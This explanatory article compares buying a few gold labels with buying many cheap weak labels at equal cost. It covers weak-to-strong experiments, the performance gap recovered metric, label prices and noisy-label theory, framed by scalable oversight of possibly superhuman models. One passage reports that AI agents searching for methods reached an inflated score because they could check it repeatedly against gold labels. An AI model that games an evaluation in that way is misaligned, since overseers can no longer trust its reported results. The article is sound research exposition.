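# A few ground-truth labels or many weak ones: comparing supervision at equal labelling cost

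## Gold labels, weak labels and the standard weak-to-strong experiment

Machine-learning models learn many tasks from labelled examples, such as a sentence, an image or a piece of code paired with the answer the model should give. Trustworthy answers usually cost the most, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy a few good labels or many poor ones. For their main experiments in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assumed that a trusted label costs $1 and a cheap one $0.10. At those prices, $100 buys 100 trusted labels or 1,000 cheap ones. The question is which purchase produces the more accurate model, and under what conditions.

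Price differences of this size occur in practice. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) gives annotation times for Cityscapes, a set of street photographs used to train models to recognise what each part of an image shows. Detailed labels for 100 photographs take 150 hours. For the same number of photographs, coarse labels take 11.6 hours, scribbles 3.6 and single points 1.2, so the time for one detailed label would cover about 13 coarse labels, 42 scribbles or 125 points.

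### The labels and their uses

A gold label is one that experimenters treat as the truth, and it is usually expensive. A weak label is cheap and often wrong. It may come from a small model, a hand-written rule, a language model or a person without the relevant expertise. The labelling budget is the total a developer may spend on labels of every kind, including those used in prompts or only to check a model during training. The price ratio is the price of a gold label divided by the price of a weak one, and it is 10 in the example above.

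A developer can use labels to fine-tune a pretrained model or to prompt it. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of text or images. Fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples, which changes its internal weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a handful of labelled examples in the model's input, before the case to be judged. With either method, the labels may teach the model something new, or they may get it to use knowledge it already has, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters to a buyer because elicitation should take far fewer labels than teaching a task from scratch.

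Much of the interest in this question comes from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems when good human judgement is scarce or costly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the term's two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition makes scalable oversight a problem of cost, so the obvious test of any method is a comparison at equal cost. Under the 2022 definition, it is less clear that good labels can be bought at all. Mallen and Belrose work from the 2016 definition. Their example is a model that writes complex software and may contain information about whether its code has security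 holes. Reliable labels for subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, so a developer would need to know how few are enough.

### Three models and one dataset

Most experiments on training strong models with weak labels follow a design that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were thinking of future models whose work people could not reliably check, such as an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. Since such models did not yet exist, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one. Their models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, from roughly the level of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

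The experimenters first split a dataset with gold labels in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the gold labels of one half, and this model becomes the weak supervisor. It then predicts answers for the other half, and these predictions are the weak labels. On the language tasks, each weak label is a probability, such as a 0.7 probability that the answer is "yes".

Next, the experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model, called the weak-to-strong student, on the weak labels alone. Last, they fine-tune another copy of the same large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues meant to represent the large model's full ability on the task. The experimenters evaluate the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the same test, scored with gold labels.

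The experiment covered three kinds of task. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, with 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to steer a chatbot's training, and the data here came from the training of ChatGPT.

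Burns and colleagues argued that a student can do better than its supervisor because a strong pretrained model already represents many of these tasks well, so the weak labels need only elicit what the model has already learned. Larger students agreed less often with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, which fits this account. But the training objective rewards imitation, mistakes included, and with unlimited data a student should copy its supervisor perfectly and gain nothing. Signs of copying appeared in reward modelling, where the true accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose early in training and then began to fall before the student had gone through the data once. Extra weak labels of the same kind can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it.

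### Performance gap recovered

To express the result as one number, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

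The PGR can fall outside that range. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on images with 19 kinds of corruption, and on 11 of them the student did worse than its supervisor, which makes the PGR negative. A small gap between supervisor and ceiling distorts the ratio more. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1537.5% and another of −1315.4%. A gain of 1.23 points across a gap of 0.08 points, for instance, would give the first figure. When supervisor and ceiling are nearly level, the ratio is of little use, and the raw accuracies are a better guide.

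### What the students recovered

On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained with labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues improved on this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student trains towards a weighted average of the weak label and its own current answer rounded to yes or no. The highest weight they put on the student's answer was 0.75. At that weight, a student that leans towards "yes" and receives a weak label of 0.3 trains towards 0.825 instead of 0.3. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less when the two models were close in size, and slightly hurt the smaller students.

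EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which is only weak evidence of a benefit at these model sizes. The basic effect is therefore well supported, but the 80% figure applies to very large gaps between supervisor and student.

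In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Reward modelling had the worst results, with students usually recovering roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task was the closest to how chatbots are actually trained, and Burns and colleagues concluded that unmodified training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

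Later work has improved weak-to-strong results for reward models, though its best score overstates the improvement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar task, judging which of two chat replies is better. Two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Each PGR was computed from gold labels, so the search used a lot of trusted information that no student trained on.

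Le and colleagues found that students trained on weak preference labels often matched or approached the gold-trained model on data like their training data, but their performance dropped on other preference datasets meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. A high PGR on one test set therefore does not guarantee that the student learned what the labels were meant to convey.

### The same number of labels at a different cost

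*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that later work adopted this pipeline, with the same three steps and the same formula. The student and the ceiling model train on the same number of examples, which matters a great deal to a buyer of labels. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's code release, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). By default, its original script splits 10,000 examples in half. The supervisor trains on one half with gold labels, while the student trains on the other half with weak labels and the ceiling model trains on that same half with gold labels. OpenAI warns that the settings are not exactly those of the published experiments, but the later study of distribution shifts also trains the student and the ceiling model on one shared set of examples.

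Two methods are count-matched when they get the same number of labels, whatever each label costs, and cost-matched when they get the same labelling budget. The strong ceiling is count-matched to the student. Take the numerical case from above, with 5,000 labels for each model and the prices of $1 and $0.10:

| Training of the strong model | Labels | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong student | 5,000 weak | $500 | 80% |
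| Strong ceiling | 5,000 gold | $5,000 | 90% |
| Gold labels at the student's cost | 500 gold | $500 | unknown |

The standard experiment does not include the last row, the strong model's accuracy with 500 gold labels, which a buyer needs to compare the two options. The weak labels were a bad purchase if that accuracy is 85% and a good one if it is 75%, but the PGR is 0.5 in both cases because its formula does not use this figure. PGR measures the share of the gap that the student recovers when weak labels replace the same number of gold ones. This is reasonable for someone who expects to have no gold labels, as Burns and colleagues did for the superhuman case, but it cannot settle how to spend $500. There is also no reason to assume that the missing figure is low, since a prompt with five gold examples rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks for Burns and colleagues' largest models. Mallen and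 Belrose likewise criticise the 2023 experiments for not exploring spending part of the budget on fewer, better labels.

The table also understates the cost of the weak labels, because it leaves out the 5,000 gold labels that trained the supervisor. If those are counted, the student costs $5,500 and the ceiling model costs $5,000, so the ceiling model is both cheaper and more accurate. Leaving them out makes sense if the supervisor represents a human non-expert, who can already give rough answers, or a small model that the developer already has for other reasons. But a developer who bought gold labels to train a small labelling model could have fine-tuned the large model on them directly.

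*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports PGR alongside an "outperforming ratio", which compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned directly on the small gold set that trained the weak supervisor. A ratio below 1 means that the strong model would have done better trained on the gold labels. This can happen even when PGR is fairly high. For example, if the supervisor scores 70%, the student 85% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.75. But if the strong model reaches 88% when fine-tuned on the supervisor's gold labels alone, using weak labels has made the result three points worse.

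## How to price the labels and set up an equal-cost comparison

An equal-cost comparison starts with what the money can buy. Let p_g and p_w be the prices of a gold label and a weak label, and let n_g and n_w be the numbers that a developer buys. The labelling budget B is then

B = p_g n_g + p_w n_w

Gold-only training uses no weak labels (n_w = 0), weak-only training uses no gold labels (n_g = 0), and mixed training uses both. For example, if a gold label costs $1 and a weak label costs $0.10, $100 buys 40 gold labels and 600 weak ones.

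Dividing the equation by p_g gives B/p_g = n_g + n_w/r, where r is the price ratio. The comparison therefore depends only on the price ratio and the budget counted in gold labels, so an experimenter doesn't need prices in real currency. Mallen and Belrose use a fictitious dollar equal to the price of one gold label. They expect gold labels for the problems they have in mind to cost orders of magnitude more than one US dollar. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) also use the cost of one expensive rating as their unit in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, which studies how to divide a budget between a cheap and an expensive rater when measuring a model's quality.

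### Running the comparison

1. Fix the price of each kind of label before any training. If the weak price is uncertain, use several. Mallen and Belrose set it at $0.50, $0.10 and $0.01, which gives price ratios of 2, 10 and 100.
2. List every label that any of the methods uses, with its source and price, including labels that never enter a training set.
3. Choose several budgets. At each one, train the same strong model on gold labels alone, on weak labels alone and on a few mixtures. Mallen and Belrose's budgets rise from $5 to $4,097 in roughly fourfold steps, which leaves enough points at the low end, where accuracy changes fastest.
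4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, drawing a new sample of labels each time.
5. Plot accuracy against total cost, with one curve for each method and a band for the spread between seeds.

Repetition matters most at small budgets, because a sample of ten labels can easily be unusually good or bad by chance. Mallen and Belrose used three seeds in their experiments on model size, and seven when one of the training stages had ten examples or fewer. Le Scao and Rush (2021) ran every experiment in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* four times, for a total of 1,892 training runs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which studies how language models can reduce human annotation in statistical analysis, repeats the sampling of human labels 2,000 times. Within each repetition, the paired methods get identical labels, so neither can do better just by getting a better sample.

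All the methods also need equally careful training. With weak labels at $0.50 each and a budget of $257, Mallen and Belrose's basic method did best when 90% of the labels were weak, reaching 63% accuracy. When they added two worked examples to the prompt, buying only gold labels worked best, at 73%, though accuracy varied widely between seeds. A poorly trained gold-only baseline can therefore make weak labels look like the better buy.

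A developer has to choose a mixture before buying the labels, which is harder than picking the best one from a finished graph. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose report the highest average accuracy among all the mixtures they tried. These include gold-only and weak-only training, so the reported figure cannot be lower than either, and chance alone will tend to push it a little above both. An experimenter can imitate the developer's position by using results from other tasks, or validation labels paid for out of the same budget, to choose the mixture.

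### Labels outside the training set

A developer also pays for labels that no model trains on. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) recommends counting every example used to decide any aspect of learning, including the prompt, the model's architecture and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) points out that earlier "K-shot" studies collected K examples per class for training and another K per class for development. With two classes and K at 16, such a study used 64 labels, twice the 32 that "16-shot" implies.

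Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a held-out set stops improving, and the labels for that set are easy to leave out of the budget. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the best point as measured with gold labels, PGR rose by about 15 percentage points. They did not consider this valid, because their design assumes a supervisor without gold labels. Mallen and Belrose count the validation labels for both training stages in the budget. They leave out the gold labels they used to tune learning rates, but those labels came from two datasets outside their main cost comparison, and a developer could reuse those learning rates at no cost.

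Building the weak labeller can also require gold labels. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) put 30 worked examples in the prompt of a language model, which then marked the aspects of a restaurant that reviewers praised or criticised in German. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) inspected gold-labelled examples before writing keyword rules to label text automatically. They inspected 250 for a dataset of product reviews and 24 for a dataset of contract terms.

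These extra labels can cost more than the weak labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowdworkers or from GPT-5.2. They report costs of $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 for GPT-5.2's labels on all 25,974 comments in their pool, so the human labels cost about 11 times as much. Neither total includes the roughly 180 human-labelled comments used for early stopping with every classifier. At least three annotators labelled each of those comments. The whole study bought about 8,150 individual judgements for $416, or roughly $0.05 each, so labelling the 180 comments would have cost about $33, more than all of GPT-5.2's labels.

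The same arithmetic lowers the price of the human training labels. Hakimi and colleagues divide $416 by 5,000 comments and get $0.083 per label, but the 3,800 training comments had only one annotator each. At $0.05 per judgement, they cost about $194. With the early-stopping labels added to both sides, the totals are about $227 and $61, so the human labels cost less than four times as much. *Beyond Hard Labels* avoids this ambiguity by stating that one unit of budget is one human judgement. Each sentence from one of its datasets comes with five judgements, so 500 units cover 100 sentences.

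Labels used only to measure the final result can stay out of the budget, because every method shares them and a developer who skipped the comparison would not need them. If anyone also uses them to make choices, they belong in the budget. Burns and colleagues checked their students against gold labels many times while improving their methods. To limit the effect of this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that work.

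### Fixed and marginal cost

The marginal cost of a label is the price of one more. A fixed cost arises once, however many labels follow: writing the instructions, finding qualified annotators, building a labelling model. If F is the fixed cost, the equation becomes

B = F + p_g n_g + p_w n_w

A fixed cost F on the weak side adds F/n_w to the price of each of the n_w weak labels. Hakimi and colleagues spent $6.14 on a model that discarded off-topic comments, but their price of $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label excludes it. Spread over their 25,974 labels, it adds only about $0.0002 each. A developer who wanted only 530 labels would pay more than a cent extra for each, over ten times the marginal price.

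Mallen and Belrose's prices leave out a much larger fixed cost, the 8,000 gold labels for the task that they used to fine-tune their weak labeller. At $1 each, these would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in their tables ($4,097). A developer with $4,097 in total could not have built the labeller and would have had to buy gold labels.

Spreading the $8,000 over many labels helps only partly. The labeller produced up to 58,500 weak labels for a task, including labels for its own 8,000 training examples. Even at 58,500 labels, the fixed cost adds almost $0.14 to each, more than the assumed price of $0.10, and the price ratio falls from 10 to about 4. In general, a weak label is cheaper than a gold one only if F/n_w + p_w is less than p_g, so n_w must exceed F/(p_g − p_w). Here the developer would need at least 8,889 weak labels for each to cost less than a gold label, and the weak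 labels would still be less accurate.

A good reply is that the weak model stands in for a person, and this also applies to the supervisor's gold labels in the standard weak-to-strong experiment. A non-expert who will judge code for a tenth of an expert's fee already has whatever skill the job requires, and nobody charges that person's schooling to a labelling budget. On this view, the 8,000 gold labels are an expense of running the experiment. They were needed to imitate an error-prone labeller, and a developer who hires a real one does not pay for them.

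The reply works for Mallen and Belrose's purpose, which is to study a range of possible prices without tying the result to one kind of labeller. But it makes the $0.10 an assumed wage, which an experimenter would have to check against what real non-experts charge and how often they are wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different types of errors from people. The reply also does not cover a developer who has to buy the labeller's gold labels, as in the standard experiment. A general-purpose language model already on sale, however, may need no gold labels beyond those in its prompt. The right figure depends on which of these cases the weak labeller represents, so an experimenter should report the total cost with and without F.

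If a method can't work without a fixed set of gold labels, the gold-only method should get them too. One method of Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with 200 expensive ratings, which it uses to estimate how reliable the cheap rater is. The researchers give the same 200 to the baseline, which uses only expensive ratings.

### What labels cost in practice

Most published prices for the preference labels used in reward modelling come from short calculations. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies Google Cloud's rate for human annotation, $0.11 per 50 words, to an example of 304 words. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) assumes three minutes of human work at $15 an hour. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports the cost of having three people label each pair of replies. For sentiment labels, Donhauser and colleagues paid about £828 to have three crowdworkers label each of 2,000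 examples. They estimated the price of a model's label from about 10,000 tokens per example.

| Task and source | Human label | Model label | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Preference, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* | $0.75 | $0.05 | 15 |
| Preferences among nine replies to one prompt, *HRLAIF* | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 | over 400 |
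| Sentiment, self-hosted model, Donhauser and colleagues | £0.41 | at most $0.0025 | about 220 or more |
| Sentiment, GPT-5.2 Pro, Donhauser and colleagues | £0.41 | about $0.36 | about 1.5 |

The sentiment ratios assume an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. They differ by a factor of more than 100, although the human labels are the same, because GPT-5.2 Pro costs far more per token than a model run on the developer's own machines. At a ratio of 1.5, the language model's labels are not cheap compared with human ones.

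Prices also need to be in the same units. Nine replies make 36 pairs, and human labelling costs ¥6.3 per pair. Dividing that figure by the model's price for a whole prompt would give a misleading ratio of about 20. Price doesn't track quality closely either. In *HRLAIF*, the ¥0.32 method picked the right answer on about 56% of maths problems, while a multi-stage method reached 80% for another ¥0.03 per prompt.

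The human labels in the table are not necessarily ground truth. In the sentiment study, experts set the ground truth and the crowdworkers' labels were one of the error-prone alternatives, so £0.41 is the price of a weak label. Donhauser and colleagues give no price for the experts. The calculation in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also leaves out expert rates, annotator training and the cost of setting up the model. Ratios of 11 or 15 may therefore be too low for tasks that need experts.

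Some studies report what they paid experts. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians with at least five years of clinical practice $4 per instance. In law, *KoBLEX* (2025) paid an expert about $75 for 80 question-and-answer items, or just under $1 and two minutes each, whereas *PLawBench* (2026) reports an average of three hours and more than 100 yuan per question. The *KoBLEX* experts revised and evaluated existing items, while the *PLawBench* experts wrote questions and reference answers from legal documents. A price for "expert labels" therefore means little without a description of the job, and the ratio of 1,600 between $4 for a medical judgement and $0.0025 for a restaurant review is not a meaningful price comparison.

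When pay is confidential, relative prices are enough. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) sets the cost of a doctor, a senior PhD researcher and a junior one at 5:2:1, based on typical salaries. Salaries give the right ratio only if all three take about the same time per label.

### Three ways to report the result

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how accurate each method is at that budget. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), which adapts hate-speech classifiers to new datasets, reports results this way. It measures AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. With 200 purchased human labels, mean AUC was 0.765 for human labels alone and 0.865 when the experimenters added labels from a language model. Another way of generating the extra labels gave 0.807. It trailed the first method by 0.058 at 200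 purchased labels but by only 0.013 at 2,000, so a result at one budget is a poor guide to results at another.

A developer who needs a certain accuracy will want the cheapest way to reach it. *Beyond Hard Labels* compares the annotation budgets that different methods need for the same error. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the "effective budget" of a mixed method as what it would cost to achieve the same precision with the expensive rater alone. In one test, which estimated how often GPT-4 beats another chatbot, their best policy needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone.

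The choice of target accuracy can affect such a result, and Le Scao and Rush offer a way to avoid choosing just one. They compared fine-tuning with and without a written description of the task. At every accuracy that both methods reached, they measured how many more labels one method needed than the other, then averaged the differences. This average equals the area between the two curves on a graph of accuracy against labels, divided by the range of accuracies that both methods reached. The task description saved about 3,500 labels on one dataset of sentence pairs and 90 on another, but on a third task it was equivalent to losing 424 labels. An experimenter can use the same calculation to express the benefit of weak labels as a number of gold labels.

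The crossover point is the number of gold labels at which a developer can stop using weak labels. Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of gold labels for a model trained on gold labels alone and for one trained first on weak labels and then on the same gold labels. The curves crossed below 200 gold labels on four of six older datasets and above 1,000 on two new ones. On another new dataset, they had not crossed at 200 gold labels, the most available. Such a result is accurately reported as "no crossover up to 200".

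A crossover on this kind of graph leaves out the cost of the weak labels. If writing the rules behind them took 250 gold labels, then weak labels plus 1,000 gold ones should be compared with gold-only training on 1,250, or more if the weak labels had other costs, and the crossover comes earlier. The crossover also doesn't show how large the advantage is on either side, which may be ten points or a fraction of one. Of the three measures, accuracy at several fixed budgets is the most useful to publish, because readers can work out the other two from the full curves.

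### From PGR to a number of gold labels

An experimenter who has a gold-only learning curve can also convert a PGR into a cost, measured in gold labels. Let w be the weak supervisor's accuracy, c the strong ceiling, and g(n) the strong model's accuracy after training on n gold labels. The student's accuracy is w + PGR × (c − w), and the equivalent number of gold labels is the n at which g(n) reaches that accuracy.

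Take the earlier case of a supervisor at 70%, a student at 80% and a ceiling at 90%, where PGR is 0.5. Suppose now that the student trained on 20,000 weak labels, at a cost of $2,000, and the ceiling model on 20,000 gold ones. Here are two invented learning curves that both fit those figures:

| Gold labels | Cost | Accuracy, fast curve | Accuracy, slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $50 | 80% | 53% |
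| 500 | $500 | 87% | 65% |
| 5,000 | $5,000 | 89% | 80% |
| 20,000 | $20,000 | 90% | 90% |

On the fast curve, $50 of gold labels would have done as well as $2,000 of weak ones. On the slow curve, matching the student takes $5,000 of gold labels, so the weak labels save $3,000. Weak labels are cheaper for reaching 80% whenever the ratio of the gold label price to the weak label price exceeds n_w divided by the number of gold labels needed to match the student. That threshold is 400 on the fast curve and 4 on the slow one, although PGR is 0.5 on both.

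Real learning curves vary too. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, gold-only training averaged 50%, no better than guessing, at $17 and reached 80% at $1,025, so a student at 80% on those tasks would be worth about 1,000 gold labels. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models to monitor their conversations. The classifiers made half of their achievable gain after a median of 22 examples when detecting high-stakes situations or harmful replies, and after 164 when judging whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Most of the examples were synthetic, but the instruction task also needed the most data when the examples were real. The curve also depends on the model. On a benchmark of exam questions, 256 gold labels were enough to elicit most of what Llama-3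 70B could do, but not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B.

A learning curve from another task or model is therefore a poor basis for converting a published PGR, so the experimenter has to measure one on the same task and model. This needs no new labels, only computing time to train the model on random subsets of 50, 500 and 5,000 of the gold labels already used for the ceiling model.

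## How many weak labels one gold label is worth in theory

Without a measured learning curve, we can still use theory to estimate roughly how many weak labels one gold label is worth. The number depends mainly on the kind of mistakes in the weak labels. Random mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate, so enough weak labels can replace a gold one, but systematic mistakes recur on the same kinds of example, and a model may learn them however many weak labels it gets.

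### Random errors

Suppose every example has a correct yes-or-no answer and each weak label is wrong with probability e, independently of the example and the other labels. Training then resembles choosing, from a set of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Take a correct rule and a rival that is wrong on 10% of examples. With gold labels, the correct rule disagrees with none of them and the rival with 10%, a gap of 10 points. Now let e be 0.3. The correct rule disagrees with every wrong label, or 30% of the total. The rival disagrees with the correct labels on the 10% of examples it gets wrong, and with the wrong labels on the other 90%. That makes 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%, so the gap is now only 4 points. In general, for a rival that is wrong on a share d of examples, the gap is

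d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e − e = d(1 − 2e)

Random errors therefore multiply the gap by 1 − 2e. The learner has to detect what remains in a finite sample, where chance shifts a measured percentage by an amount proportional to 1/√n for n labels. A gap k times smaller takes k² times as many labels to detect. Here k is 1/(1 − 2e), so one gold label is worth about 1/(1 − 2e)² weak ones:

| Accuracy of the weak labels | Weak labels per gold label |
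|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 6.25 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 55% | 100 |

The right-hand column is also the price ratio at which gold and weak labels break even. For a price ratio r, the break-even accuracy of the weak labels is (1 + 1/√r)/2. At Mallen and Belrose's three ratios of 2, 10 and 100, this is about 85%, 66% and 55%.

The result goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), in which Angluin and Laird proved that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works at any error rate e below one half. The number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². They illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed the contraband. The official doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules gives an estimate of it.

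The square-root argument is approximate, and it underestimates the value of gold labels when one of the candidate rules is exactly right. A single gold label on an example where two rules differ eliminates the wrong rule, whereas a weak label only shifts the odds. For two rules that rarely differ and a learner that wants high confidence, using the exact probabilities makes one gold label worth 1/(√(1 − e) − √e)² weak labels. That is 2.5 weak labels at 90% accuracy and 12 at 70%. If a gold label costs 10 times as much as a weak one, weak labels must be 72% accurate to break even, rather than 66%.

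Overall accuracy can also mislead when one of the answers is rare. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows the error rate to differ between the two answers. Let e₊ be the share of true "yes" cases that the labeller marks "no", and e₋ the share of true "no" cases marked "yes". In the paper's error bound, the term that depends on the model's complexity grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋). Since that term typically shrinks as 1/√n with n labels, offsetting the factor takes 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)² times as many labels.

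Suppose that 10% of code files have a security hole, and that a reviewer misses 40% of the holes but never raises a false alarm. This reviewer labels 96% of the files correctly. The simpler formula then gives 1.2 weak labels per gold label, but the formula with separate error rates gives 2.8. A second reviewer who marks every file as safe labels 90% of them correctly, but those labels are worth nothing.

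Natarajan and colleagues also showed how to train on such labels. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, and they replaced the usual loss with a corrected one. When both error rates are 0.3, the corrected penalty is

(0.7 × penalty against the given label − 0.3 × penalty against the opposite label) / 0.4

The penalty is 0 when a prediction agrees with a label and 1 when it disagrees. If the prediction is correct and the weak label is right 70% of the time, the corrected penalty is −0.75 when the label is right and 1.75 when it is wrong. Over many labels, the corrected penalty averages 0, the same as with gold labels. But its two values are 2.5 points apart instead of 1, and averaging out that extra spread takes 2.5² = 6.25 times as many labels. On synthetic data with 40% of the labels wrong, Natarajan and colleagues still reached more than 88% accuracy.

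These exchange rates assume that errors are independent and depend at most on the true answer. The corrected loss also requires the error rates, though Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments. Each weak label goes on a new example, so replacing 100 gold labels with 625 weak ones requires 625 examples, and the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining them.

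### Errors that more labels do not remove

Real labellers' errors often violate the independence assumption. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain type of security hole will miss it every time, and a model trained on that reviewer's labels can learn to miss it too.

Angluin and Laird give a small example of what goes wrong when some inputs are mislabelled more often than others. There are two kinds of input, and the correct answer to both is "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of inputs and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the second makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. Overall, fewer than half the labels are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of them, but a rule that answers "no" to the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so it fits the labels better. With more labels, the learner becomes more likely to choose this rule, which is wrong on 10% of inputs. If errors were equally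 likely on every input, a gold label would be worth about 3,900 of these weak labels, but here no number of them is enough.

The worst case is an adversary who can replace a fraction of the examples at will. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of learning problems, no learner can then guarantee an error rate at or below that fraction. Most weak labellers make errors that fall somewhere between random and adversarial, and their overall accuracy doesn't show where.

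### A toy model of the crossover point

A simple model shows how the two kinds of error affect a purchase. Let error mean how far the strong model's accuracy falls short of what it would reach with unlimited gold labels. Suppose that

error with n gold labels = a/√n

error with n weak labels = a/((1 − 2e)√n) + b

The constant a reflects how many labels the model needs to learn the task, e is the rate of random errors, and b is the error that remains however many weak labels are used. If a = 2, b = 0.05, e = 0.3 and a gold label costs 10 times as much as a weak one, a budget of B gold labels gives gold-only training an error of 2/√B. The same budget buys 10B weak labels, so weak-only training has an error of 5/√(10B) + 0.05, or about 1.58/√B + 0.05.

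| Budget, in gold labels | Gold-only error | Weak-only error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31.6 points | 30.0 points |
| 70 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 1,600 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The two errors are equal when 0.42/√B = 0.05, which puts the crossover point at about 70 gold labels. Gold-only training wins at every larger budget. In general, the crossover is at

B = (a/b)² × (1 − 1/((1 − 2e)√r))²

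as long as r is greater than 1/(1 − 2e)². At a lower ratio, gold labels win at every budget.

The crossover is very sensitive to b. It moves from 70 gold labels to about 440 if b falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and to about 18 if b rises to 0.10. Making weak labels cheaper helps much less than lowering b. A price ratio of 100 moves the crossover to 900 gold labels. Above 1,600, gold-only training has lower error even if weak labels are free, because its error is then below b.

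The constants are invented, and real learning curves need not follow 1/√n. The calculation still shows why either gold or weak labels could be the better purchase for a strong pretrained model. If the model needs labels only for elicitation, a is small and the crossover comes early. But pretraining may also make the model less sensitive to the labeller's mistakes, which makes b smaller and the crossover later. The crossover depends on a and b only through the ratio a/b, so halving both would leave it unchanged.

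### How far a student can escape its supervisor's errors

In a weak-to-strong experiment, b is the gap that remains between the student and the strong ceiling once more weak labels no longer help. It equals (1 − PGR) times the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies its supervisor (a PGR of 0) has a b of 0.20. With the toy model's other values, gold-only training would overtake this student at 4 gold labels. The crossover rises to 18 gold labels at a PGR of 0.5 and to about 110 at a PGR of 0.8. The more the student generalises beyond its supervisor, the larger the budget at which weak labels remain competitive.

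In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) try to explain when this generalisation happens. A student can correct its supervisor's errors, and it can learn to answer examples on which the supervisor was not confident, even if it never trained on them. They show that earlier theory of learning from weak labels accounts for neither effect, so an estimate that sets b equal to the supervisor's whole shortfall can be much too pessimistic.

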